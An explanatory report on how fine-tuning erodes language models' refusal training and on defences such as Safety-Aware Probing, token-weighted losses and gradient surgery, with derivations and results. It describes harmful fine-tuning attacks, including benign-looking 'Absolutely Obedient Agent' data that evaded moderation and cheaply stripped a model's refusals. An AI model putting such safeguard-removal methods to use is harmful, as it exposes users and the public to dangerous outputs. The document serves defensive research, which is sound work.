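# Protecting safety behaviour during fine-tuning with interpretability-derived probes: Safety-Aware Probing (SAP) and related methods

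## What happens to a model's safety when it is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one job, such as answering support tickets. Companies that release chat models first train them to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can undo much of this safety training, even when the new examples contain nothing dangerous. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University proposed Safety-Aware Probing (SAP) in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*. SAP tries to prevent the damage by altering the model's internal activations during fine-tuning. Related methods protect particular weights, hold particular activations in place, or feed measurements of the activations back into training.

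### Refusal, and how training changes it

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The model learns a great deal about the world this way, but it doesn't learn to refuse requests. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They use example conversations in which the right answer is a refusal, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers people prefer. Researchers call this safety training or safety alignment, and refusal is the part they measure most.

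Fine-tuning usually repeats the simplest piece of that process. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies prompts together with the answers the model ought to give. The result, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, is a model that "more reliably produces your desired style and content". Training minimises a loss, a single number for how badly the model predicts the supplied answers:

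L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, sᵢ for the system prompt of example i, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the answer. The loss is low when the model gives those answers a high probability. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and each training step moves the weights slightly against the gradient. The formula has no term for refusal, so a step that makes a good recipe more probable may also make a refusal less probable, and the loss does not measure this change. SFT with no safety defence is therefore the baseline for every method that tries to do better.

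Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In place of a weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that methods of this kind have brought fine-tuning within reach of individual developers.

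Text passes through a model layer by layer. For every token, each layer takes in a vector of numbers and hands a new one to the next layer. That vector is the hidden state. A probe classifier is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads some property off hidden states. To build one for harmfulness, a researcher runs a few hundred harmful and harmless requests through the model, records the hidden states at one layer, and fits a weighted sum of their entries that comes out high for the harmful requests and low for the rest. Such a probe shows that the information is there to read; it does not show that the model uses it. (The "probe" in SAP's name is something else, a vector that the method adds to hidden states during training. "Perturbation" is the less confusing word for it.)

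The refusal direction is the average hidden state over harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones, measured just before the model starts to answer. It helps produce refusals, so several defences try to keep it from changing during fine-tuning.

### Who fine-tunes, and with what intent

Benign fine-tuning is further training on data with no harmful content, by someone who does not intend to weaken the model's safeguards. Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that contains harmful examples, whether a small share hidden in an ordinary set (poisoning) or all of it. In the benign case, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-meaning user who adapts a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original model's safety training, and never checks whether it survived. In the harmful case, it describes an attacker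 who wants to remove the safeguards and either has the weights of an open model or uploads training data to a company's fine-tuning service, which runs the company's default algorithm.

A well-meaning user has good reason to run a safer training procedure if one exists, but an attacker with the weights on a private machine has none and will switch it off. Only a company that runs the training itself can impose a defence on an unwilling customer. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because customers can change a model whose weights they never see. OpenAI is now closing the service that Qi and colleagues tested. It shut self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and its remaining customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027, though anyone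 can still fine-tune a model with downloadable weights.

Fine-tuning data can be designed to remove a model's safety behaviour without containing anything harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations with no toxic material, in which the model took on the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carried out harmless instructions. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples. After ten passes over them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then OpenAI's main fine-tunable model, gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 87.3% of harmful requests, up from 0%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies another ambiguous kind of data, harmless questions that a model initially refuses, and examines when training the model to answer them also leads it to answer harmful ones.

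### How researchers count failures

Researchers usually test a model's safety by giving it a fixed list of harmful requests and having a second language model judge the answers. Qi and colleagues assembled 330 requests, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbid. This list was later called HEx-PHI. They gave GPT-4 the policy, the request and the answer, and had it score the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that score 5.

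Most later work reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. For a set H of requests it is

ASR = (1/|H|) Σ 1[judge rates the answer to x as unsafe],

where the sum runs over every request x in H and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The word "attack" is there even when nobody attacks anything. The harmful score (HS) that Wu and colleagues use for SAP has the same form: the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge model flags as unsafe. Judges differ in strictness and request lists differ in difficulty, so a score of 30% in one paper and 30% in another may describe quite different models. Comparisons inside one paper are much safer.

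### How much refusal disappears

In 2023, Qi and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, following Meta's official recipe for Llama. The harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, a similar dataset, did somewhat less damage to both. A deliberate attack using ten openly harmful examples did far more, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than twenty cents. After the benign fine-tuning, the models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more readily than other harmful requests, which may reflect gaps in the original safety training.

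Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a steeper fall with less data. They fine-tuned two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. They also made versions with extra safety training. The strongest of these, Align-10k, was trained on 10,000 harmful requests paired with explicit refusals, and complied with none of the HEx-PHI requests before fine-tuning. The shortest run made only 25 weight updates, from five passes over 100 examples in batches of twenty. The table gives their results for Alpaca, averaged over two random seeds, with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

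| Model and method | ASR before | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU, 100 | MMLU, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Align-10k, full | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Align-10k, LoRA | 0% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 63.2% |
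| Qwen 2.5, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Ten thousand extra refusals gave surprisingly little protection under full fine-tuning. Like safety training by SFT, safety training by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, was fragile. A Llama model that had learned to refuse this way went from 0% to 67.0% after the same 100 examples.

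Guo and colleagues stress that refusal suffers much more than other abilities. For a fair comparison, they taught Llama a second skill, answering science questions from the SciQ dataset, and then fine-tuned it on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. That drop is much smaller than the collapse in refusal, but it is still substantial, as is the loss of nearly fourteen points on MMLU. Llama after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples scores little better than chance, too poorly for anyone to deploy it. Two other results are better evidence that refusal suffers more. Qwen after 100 examples keeps most of its general knowledge but complies with 63.6% of harmful requests. Llama after LoRA on 5,000 examples is still usable but complies with 44.8%. The same LoRA recipe barely affected Qwen, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

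The effect of fine-tuning on safety also depends on the training data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five benign datasets, producing 138 versions. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused when asked how to rob a bank. It began to plan the robbery after LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on grade-school maths problems. Across seven of the models, Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least ten points in all 21 LoRA runs, with a median rise of 22 points. Maths and medical exam questions mostly left refusal unchanged, though the maths problems weakened it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

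### Why refusal is so easy to lose

In 2023 Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might weaken safety because the model forgets its safety training or because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Later work has proposed more precise, testable explanations.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the HEx-PHI requests. Such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even without safety training. When the researchers forced the Llama-2 base model to start its answers with "I cannot fulfill", the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 5.4%. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing how a model begins its answers,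 with little change to what follows. This also makes the training easy to reverse. During fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the gradient is largest at the first few tokens, and six steps raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

If that is right, then holding the first few tokens in place should keep a model safe while the rest of the answer adapts to the task. The 2025 paper tests this with a modified loss, which multiplies the gradient at each token position t by a weight

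wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ), with Δₜ = log p_original(token) − log p_tuned(token),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training the two models agree, Δₜ is zero and the weight is 1, as in plain SFT. Once the fine-tuned model makes the token more probable than the original model did, Δₜ turns negative and the weight shrinks, faster where βₜ is large. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the opening token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Under attack with 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 ended with an ASR of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. After benign training on chat summaries it ended at 3.2% instead of 23.4%, with nearly the same summary quality. On maths problems the constraint cost about four points of accuracy. The benign half of this evidence rests on Llama-2 alone, since the other model tested, Gemma, hardly lost any refusals under plain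 SFT.

Another possible weak point is the link between recognising harm and refusing. A model that stops refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. Measuring the refusal rate doesn't show which has happened, and the two problems need different repairs. To separate them, Cao and colleagues trained probe classifiers on each original model's hidden states and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks the start of the model's turn.

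After fine-tuning, harmful and harmless requests were still almost perfectly separated at the end of the request. In all 138 fine-tuned models, a randomly chosen harmful request scored above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in models that had kept refusing. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

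These results make simple forgetting look like a poor explanation. However, the near-perfect scores are partly due to the harmful and harmless requests coming from different collections. On requests from unfamiliar sources, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. The study also shows only that the drift accompanies the loss of refusal, not that it causes it. The pattern seems to be similar for harmful fine-tuning. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that training a model to accept harmful instructions has minimal effect on its internal judgement of harm.

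If fine-tuning breaks only the link, a few safety examples should be enough to repair it. Guo and colleagues found that ten brought the ASR back to 0% after a run on 100 benign examples, and fifty were enough after a run on 5,000. They also forced answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which cut the ASR of the damaged Align-10k model from 59.6% to 2.1%, and took this as a sign that the model's safety knowledge had survived. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Llama-2 base model, which never had safety training, responds to a refusal opening in much the same way. Copying the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing, but this result is also weaker than it seems. The model converts that state into its next token, so the copy was bound to carry most of the answer with it. The quick recovery from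 ten examples is better evidence. Guo and colleagues attribute the link's fragility to the curvature of the loss around weights in the last layers.

Shallow alignment and a fragile link are compatible, and may well be the same phenomenon. Cao and colleagues saw the drift at the end of the chat template, which is where the model computes the first token of its answer.

SAP is based on Wu and colleagues' proposal that the weight updates that improve a model at its task partly coincide with updates that make it more harmful. They measured an overlap between the two in many layers of Llama-2. If they are right, removing the overlap should protect refusal. In a related test, Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely each one's gradient matched that of harmful data, and trained only on the 100 that matched least. The ASR of Llama 3.1 still reached 52.7%, against 76.2% for a random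 100. With another ranking method the reduction was smaller, and for Align-10k the examples ranked least harmful did more harm than random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict between gradients affects how severe the damage is, but that damage can occur without it. This is evidence against the idea that a few bad examples are to blame. It is weaker evidence against Wu and colleagues' explanation, because even the least harmful examples in Alpaca may overlap with harmful updates to some degree, and SAP acts on the updates rather than the choice of examples.

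Larger learning rates and smaller batches also made the damage worse in the 2023 experiments. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* finds that refusals hold up better when the original safety data are unlike the fine-tuning task.

### Where a defence can act

These explanations suggest different places to intervene. The most accessible is the data, where whoever runs the training can filter out damaging examples or mix in refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% it had before fine-tuning. A defence can also find the weights that carry refusal and restrict how they change. It can keep hidden states close to those of the original model or, as SAP does, perturb them during training so that the resulting weight updates are safer. It can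 change the training signal, as the token-by-token weighting does, or as adding a probe classifier's output to the loss would. Finally, it can repair the model after training, with a few safety examples or a direct edit to the weights.

Which of these methods a person can use depends on their access. A customer of a closed service controls only the training data. Methods that restrict how the weights can change, or that alter the hidden states or the loss, require control of the training run. The service has that control, and so does anyone working with an open model. Repairing a model after fine-tuning requires only the finished weights. Li and colleagues sort attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. When they paired attacks from one phase with defences from another, the defences rarely worked.

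## How does SAP steer fine-tuning away from unsafe updates?

SAP's "probe" is a perturbation, written V, that SAP adds to the model's hidden states during training to make the weight updates safer, then removes afterwards. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* uses the word in its usual sense, a trained classifier, and examines such probes as a training signal. SAP freezes no part of the model, so training can still change every weight that ordinary fine-tuning would.

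### Where learning a task overlaps with becoming less safe

To steer training, SAP needs a measure of safety that has a gradient. The harmful score has none, because it comes from a judge model's verdicts on finished answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning Risks in LLMs via Safety-Aware Probing Optimization*, another version of the paper that introduced SAP, use pairs of answers instead. Each harmful request comes with a safe answer, usually a refusal, and with a harmful answer that complies. The contrastive safety loss is

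L_safety(W) = L(W, D_safe) − L(W, D_harmful)

where W stands for the model's weights, D_safe for the requests with their safe answers, and D_harmful for the same requests with their harmful answers. Each L is the ordinary training loss, a negative log probability. For a single request, then, L_safety measures how probable the harmful answer is relative to the safe one, on a logarithmic scale. Lower is safer.

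If a model has a loss of 1.2 on a refusal and 3.0 on the harmful answer, L_safety is −1.8. If fine-tuning changes these losses to 1.5 and 2.4, L_safety rises to −0.9 and the model has become less safe. Because L_safety is the difference between the two losses, it stays the same when both change equally, for example as the model adapts to a prompt format.

The gradient ∇_W L_safety points in the direction in weight space that raises this loss fastest. That is the harmful-critical direction.

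Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca to measure how much this direction overlaps with ordinary task updates. As the model learned the task, its loss on the harmful answers also fell, although Alpaca contains no such answers. This alone is weak evidence of overlap, since the loss on the safe answers may have fallen too. They also computed the cosine between the task update and the harmful-critical direction in each layer, which is more informative. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. The measured cosine was above 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training.

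That overlap is far larger than chance would give. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.004. But two gradients from the same language model are never random directions. Alpaca's answers and the harmful answers both do what the user asks, while the safe answers decline. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect a general shift towards answering rather than anything specific to harm, though such a shift could still weaken refusals. Maths problems would be a useful control, because Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on them mostly leaves refusal intact. If the cosine predicts damage, it should be much lower for maths problems than for Alpaca.

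Other measurements support this, with exceptions. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which trains on a task and on safety data together, reports that the two gradients have a negative inner product in a large fraction of steps. In those steps, improving one objective worsens the other. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the final weight changes overlapped with the directions to which safe answers are most sensitive. With full fine-tuning, their overlap score mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, but it did not do so with LoRA, which Wu and colleagues use by default.

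If the cosine of 0.3 between the task update and the harmful-critical direction held across all the trained weights, a defence that could cleanly remove the harmful-critical part of the update would lose only 0.3², or 9%, of the step's immediate progress on the task. SAP attempts something similar, but less directly.

### One training step

Write l_j for the j-th layer and x_j for the hidden state that it passes on. With SAP, the computation in a perturbed layer becomes

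x_j = l_j(x_{j−1}) + v_j

and V is the collection of all the v_j. Each v_j has the same shape as the layer's output, so it contains a separate vector for every token of every example in the batch. For ten examples of 200 tokens each, ten perturbed layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, V has about 82 million entries. SAP uses them for one weight update and throws them away. Methods that add a trait's direction during training also perturb hidden states, but they usually reuse one vector throughout.

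Perturbing hidden states can change the weight update a training example produces, because backpropagation uses those states to compute gradients. For a matrix M that maps an incoming hidden state h to Mh, the gradient is δhᵀ, where the error signal δ measures how the loss would respond to a change in Mh. Adding the perturbation V changes h in the layers above it. It also changes the model's prediction, which changes the error signals throughout the network.

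SAP chooses V with the help of a small hypothetical step in the harmful direction, ΔW_harmful = ε∇_W L_safety(W), where ε is a small positive number. Wu and colleagues define the "safe-useful loss" as

L_su(W, V) = L_useful(W + ΔW_harmful, V) − L_useful(W, V)

where L_useful is the loss on the task. L_su is the amount by which the task loss would rise if the weights took that harmful step. When it is positive, becoming more harmful would make the model worse at the task, so task training moves away from harm. When it is negative, becoming more harmful would make the model better at the task, and gradient descent moves that way. The positive cosines on Alpaca imply that L_su tends to be negative at the start. SAP looks for a V that raises it.

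The published algorithm repeats the following steps, shown with the default settings from the experiments. The experiments use 2,000 task examples, 50 contrastive pairs, LoRA at rank 8 and the AdamW optimiser.

1. Take the next batch of ten task examples.
2. Compute the harmful step ΔW_harmful = ε∇_W L_safety(W_k) from the contrastive pairs at the current weights W_k, with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁵.
3. Set V to zero.
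4. Compute the gradient of L_su with respect to V. This takes two measurements on the task batch, one with the weights at W_k + ΔW_harmful and one with the weights at W_k. Subtract the second from the first.
5. Set V_safe = β∇_V L_su, with β = 0.05. Do this for layers 11 to 20 and leave V at zero in all other layers.
6. Run the batch through the model with V_safe in place, and compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the weights.
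7. Apply that gradient to the original weights: W_{k+1} = W_k − α∇_W L_useful(W_k, V_safe), with α = 10⁻⁴.
8. After the last batch, return the weights without V.

SAP uses the harmful step only to find out which hidden states would make harm less useful for the task, and the model never takes that step. The 50 refusals affect the weights only through V, not as examples mixed into the training data. The contrastive loss has no lower limit, since a model can always make the harmful answers less probable, so minimising it directly could damage the model without end. Using the refusals only through V avoids this.

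V also acts on the task examples, not on harmful requests. While the model learns to write a headline or correct a sentence, V makes small changes to its hidden states for that example. Any benefit for refusals has to come through the weights that remain after training.

Each SAP step needs roughly four backward passes through the model, compared with one for plain SFT: one for the contrastive loss, two for V and one for the final update. Wu and colleagues chose the middle layers because those gave the lowest harmful scores in their tests, although other choices also worked.

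The perturbation V is approximately proportional to the product of the sizes ε and β, which is 10⁻⁶ by default, so doubling either one roughly doubles V. But ε also affects accuracy. If ε is large, L_su is a poor estimate of the slope at the current weights. If it is very small, the two gradients in step 4 are almost identical, and rounding errors can be larger than the difference between them.

### What SAP takes from sharpness-aware minimisation

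The pattern of perturbing a model, taking a gradient there and applying it to the original weights comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM to make models do better on data they had not seen in training. A model can fit its training data with weights that sit in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small move in the wrong direction raises the loss sharply. SAM looks for a broad valley by solving

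min over w of max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e)

SAM chooses weights w for which the loss stays low even after the worst small change e, of length at most ρ. Finding that change exactly would take a lot of computation, so SAM approximates it with one gradient step, e = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖. It moves the weights by e, computes a new gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Each update therefore needs two backward passes. Foret and colleagues used SAM to reduce the error of one image classifier on the CIFAR-10 benchmark from 2.2% to 1.6%.

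SAP keeps this two-level structure and, like SAM, solves the inner problem with a single step. V_safe depends on the weights, but SAP treats it as a constant when computing the final gradient, just as SAM treats e. Foret and colleagues tried keeping the terms this omits in an early experiment with SAM and, to their surprise, got worse results.

SAM changes the weights to make the task loss as high as possible, while SAP changes hidden states to make harmful updates less useful. SAM's perturbation always has length ρ, but SAP doesn't fix the size of V, which depends on the size of the gradient of L_su and can vary from batch to batch.

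SAM uses no safety data, so it is a natural control for SAP. Guo and colleagues tested a variant called adaptive SAM (ASAM) while fine-tuning on Alpaca. After 100 examples, the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 32.7% with ASAM and 63.6% with SFT. After 5,000 examples, ASAM no longer helped, and the rates were 60.3% and 57.9%. ASAM helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct little at either dataset size. Guo and colleagues conclude that the protection weakens with more data, though in the Llama model with the strongest extra safety training (Align-10k), the reduction in attack success rate stayed at about 18 points. The ASAM runs also used batches half as large and so made twice as many updates, which makes the comparison with SFT less clean. General smoothness seems to be an unreliable protection, and if SAP does better, its safety data are the most likely reason.

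*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) is closer to SAP because it also perturbs hidden states, but it does so during safety training, before the model is released. It found that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden states on safety data, and proposed preparing the model for such shifts. According to *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), a first pass finds a perturbation for every layer, and a second pass trains the model to give safe answers with those perturbations in place. Storing perturbations for all layers takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* perturbs only some layers.

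Vaccine, like SAM, uses a worst-case perturbation. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains that it points in the direction that raises the safety-training loss fastest, scaled to a fixed length. Vaccine trains the model to stay safe despite this harmful perturbation. SAP's perturbation is meant to help, and is applied while the model learns a customer's task. A developer can apply Vaccine before releasing a model, without knowing what customers will later train it on, but SAP requires control of that later training run.

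### Why raising L_su should make the next update safer

Wu and colleagues give a short derivation of the link between L_su and safety. It is easiest to follow as an estimate of the safety loss after one update. Let W′ be the weights after a step of ordinary gradient descent with V in place:

W′ = W − α∇_W L_useful(W, V)

For a small change in the weights, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change. Applied to the safety loss, this gives

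L_safety(W′) ≈ L_safety(W) − α∇_W L_safety(W) · ∇_W L_useful(W, V)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The same rule applied to the definition of L_su, where the change in the weights is ε∇_W L_safety(W), gives

L_su(W, V) ≈ ε∇_W L_safety(W) · ∇_W L_useful(W, V)

Both lines contain the same inner product. Substituting one into the other leaves

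L_safety(W′) ≈ L_safety(W) − (α/ε) L_su(W, V)

V appears only in the last term, so a V that raises L_su lowers the safety loss after the next update. With the default settings, α/ε is 5, so raising L_su by one unit lowers the next safety loss by about five units. Differentiating with respect to V gives the result as Wu and colleagues state it: ∇_V L_su ≈ −(ε/α)∇_V L_safety.

Under the formula, the next update should be safer than it would have been without V, but the model can still become less safe. If L_su rises from −0.10 to −0.08, it is still negative, so the safety loss still increases, but by less. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, the running total of L_su fell steeply under SFT and less steeply under SAP. V therefore works as intended, but because L_su is also the quantity that SAP optimises, separate tests are needed to show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

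Several approximations went into the formula:

- It covers a single step, and the step has to be small enough that the safety gradient hardly changes along the way.
- ε has to be small, so that L_su reflects the slope of the task loss and not its curvature.
- V has to be small for two reasons. A single step in V may otherwise overshoot and lower L_su. And the final gradient comes from the perturbed model, so it is a good guide to improving the model without V only if the two are similar.
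- The update has to be plain gradient descent. The experiments use AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the inner product in the derivation no longer describes the step exactly.

The contrastive loss is a proxy for safety. It covers 50 requests, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and a model could do well on those pairs while becoming more likely to give harmful answers to other requests.

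The restriction to a single step has drawn the most theoretical attention. Springer and colleagues study what happens over many steps, treating training as a smooth path. If g is the gradient of the task loss at the start and t is training time, the weights move by approximately

−t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g

The second term describes how the path bends as the gradient changes. Springer and colleagues distinguish two cases. If g already overlaps with the directions on which safety depends, the model moves along them in proportion to t, and the loss of safety grows as t². If g is nearly perpendicular to those directions, the bending can still move the model along them in proportion to t², and the loss of safety then grows as t⁴. Training looks harmless at first in this second case, but refusals then fail quickly. They conclude that a defence based on the directions at the start of training will fail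 unless it keeps updating them.

SAP recomputes the harmful-critical direction at every step, which makes it a re-estimated protection in this report's terms. The overlap that Wu and colleagues measured on Alpaca belongs to the case in which damage starts immediately. But each V accounts for only one update. If a step that looks safe moves the weights to a point where learning the task requires more harmful updates, L_su contains no term for that, and SAP can respond only once it happens. The theorem concerns training with no defence, so it does not show that SAP fails. A method that removed the sensitive part of every update would keep the model from drifting along the original sensitive directions, however much the path curved, and would fail only if those directions changed.

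### A worked example with two weights

A model with two weights shows how a temporary change to hidden states can leave a lasting change in the weights. Its output is

y = p·h₁ + q·h₂

where p and q are the weights and h = (1, 1) + v is a hidden state with two entries. The vector v is the perturbation. Both weights start at 0.5, so y = 1 without v. The task is to produce an output of 2, with loss ½(y − 2)². Raising q makes the model more harmful and changing p has no effect on safety, so q itself can serve as the safety loss.

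Under plain SFT, the error, y − 2, is −1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the matching entry of h, so both gradients are −1. A step of size 0.1 raises p and q to 0.6. The output rises to 1.2, and half of that increase comes from the harmful weight.

SAP first imagines a harmful step. With ε = 0.1, this raises q to 0.6 and leaves p alone. The output would be 1.1 and the error −0.9. The gradient of the task loss with respect to v is the error times the weights. At the imagined point it is −0.9 × (0.5, 0.6) = (−0.45, −0.54), and at the real one it is −1 × (0.5, 0.5) = (−0.5, −0.5). The gradient of L_su is the difference between them:

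(−0.45, −0.54) − (−0.5, −0.5) = (0.05, −0.04)

With β = 5, v becomes (0.25, −0.20), and the hidden state changes from (1, 1) to (1.25, 0.80). The perturbed output is 1.025, and the error is −0.975. The gradient is now −0.975 × 1.25 ≈ −1.22 for p and −0.975 × 0.80 = −0.78 for q. After a step of 0.1, p is 0.622 and q is 0.578.

Removing v returns the hidden state to (1, 1), and the output is 1.20, the same as after plain SFT. But q has grown by 0.078 instead of 0.1, which is 22% less. The perturbation made h₁ larger and h₂ smaller, so raising p helped the task more and raising q helped it less. Gradient descent therefore put more of the change into p, the harmless weight, and the weights stayed that way after v was removed.

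The derivation predicts this fairly well. Here α/ε = 1, and moving v by (0.25, −0.20) along a gradient of (0.05, −0.04) should raise L_su by about 0.0205, so q should end 0.0205 lower than under plain SFT. The true difference is 0.022. The gradient of L_su also depends on the size of ε. With an extremely small ε, it would point along (0.05, −0.05), so an ε of 0.1 already distorts its second entry by a fifth.

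SAP computes the harmful-critical direction in its second step, and at that point there is a more direct option. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the conflicting part of the task gradient itself. If g_user is the gradient of the task loss and g_align the gradient of a safety loss, and their inner product is negative, it replaces g_user by

g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

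It then adds a multiple of g_align so that the model also becomes safer. In the example, g_user is (−1, −1) and g_align is (0, 1). Removing the conflict leaves (−1, 0), so p grows and q stays the same. (NeuronGuard makes a similar correction, but picks at random which of the two gradients to change, so that the correction doesn't always favour the same objective.) The table compares one step of each method, without the added safety term.

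| Update | p | q | y without v | Growth in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Plain SFT | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.20 | 0.100 |
| SAP | 0.622 | 0.578 | 1.20 | 0.078 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.600 | 0.500 | 1.10 | 0 |

Surgery protects q completely but makes half as much progress in this step, while SAP learns faster and protects q less. Repeating surgery would still teach the task in full, with p ending at 1.5 and q at 0.5. This two-weight example can't show which method works better in a language model, where the harmful-critical direction comes from a small sample and removing it exactly may achieve less than it seems to. But surgery needs fewer backward passes, and Wu and colleagues did not include it among the six defences they compared with SAP, so it remains unclear whether SAP's use of hidden states is worth the extra computation.

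The example also shows why the choice of optimiser matters. AdamW divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, this cancels the size of the gradient and leaves only its sign. Both p and q would then grow by the full step of 0.1, with or without v, and SAP would give no protection. In a real network, the harmful-critical direction involves many weights, and V can change the signs of their gradients and how those gradients vary from batch to batch. AdamW does not cancel these changes. Wu and colleagues did find lower harmful scores with AdamW, but the derivation doesn't fully explain this result.

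A large perturbation can also stop learning too early. With β = 5, repeated SAP steps bring the perturbed output to 2, where the error is zero and learning stops, with p at about 0.81 and q at about 0.72. Without v, which supplied part of that output, the output is only 1.54. SAP seems to prevent more than half of the harmful change that plain SFT would cause by raising q to 1, but mostly by learning less of the task, since a plain run stopped at the same output of 1.54 would have q at 0.77. A smaller β would bring the final output closer to 2 but shift less of the change from q to p. In a language model, a lower harmful score should therefore count in SAP's favour only if the model has learned the task equally well. Wu and colleagues report task performance close to that of SFT, so their default V does not seem to cause a shortfall of this size.

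So far, the model could learn the task harmlessly by changing p. Suppose instead that p is fixed, so only q can raise the output. Plain SFT again raises q to 0.6, which brings the output to 1.1. SAP finds the same v as before and raises q to 0.578, for an output of 1.078. Both the harmful change and the progress on the task are 22% smaller than with plain SFT. Without v, the output can reach 2 only if q reaches 1.5, whichever training method is used. A small V delays this, while a large V prevents it by leaving the task unlearned. With β = 5, training ends with q at about 1.03 and the output at 1.53. Gradient surgery would prevent the model from learning anything.

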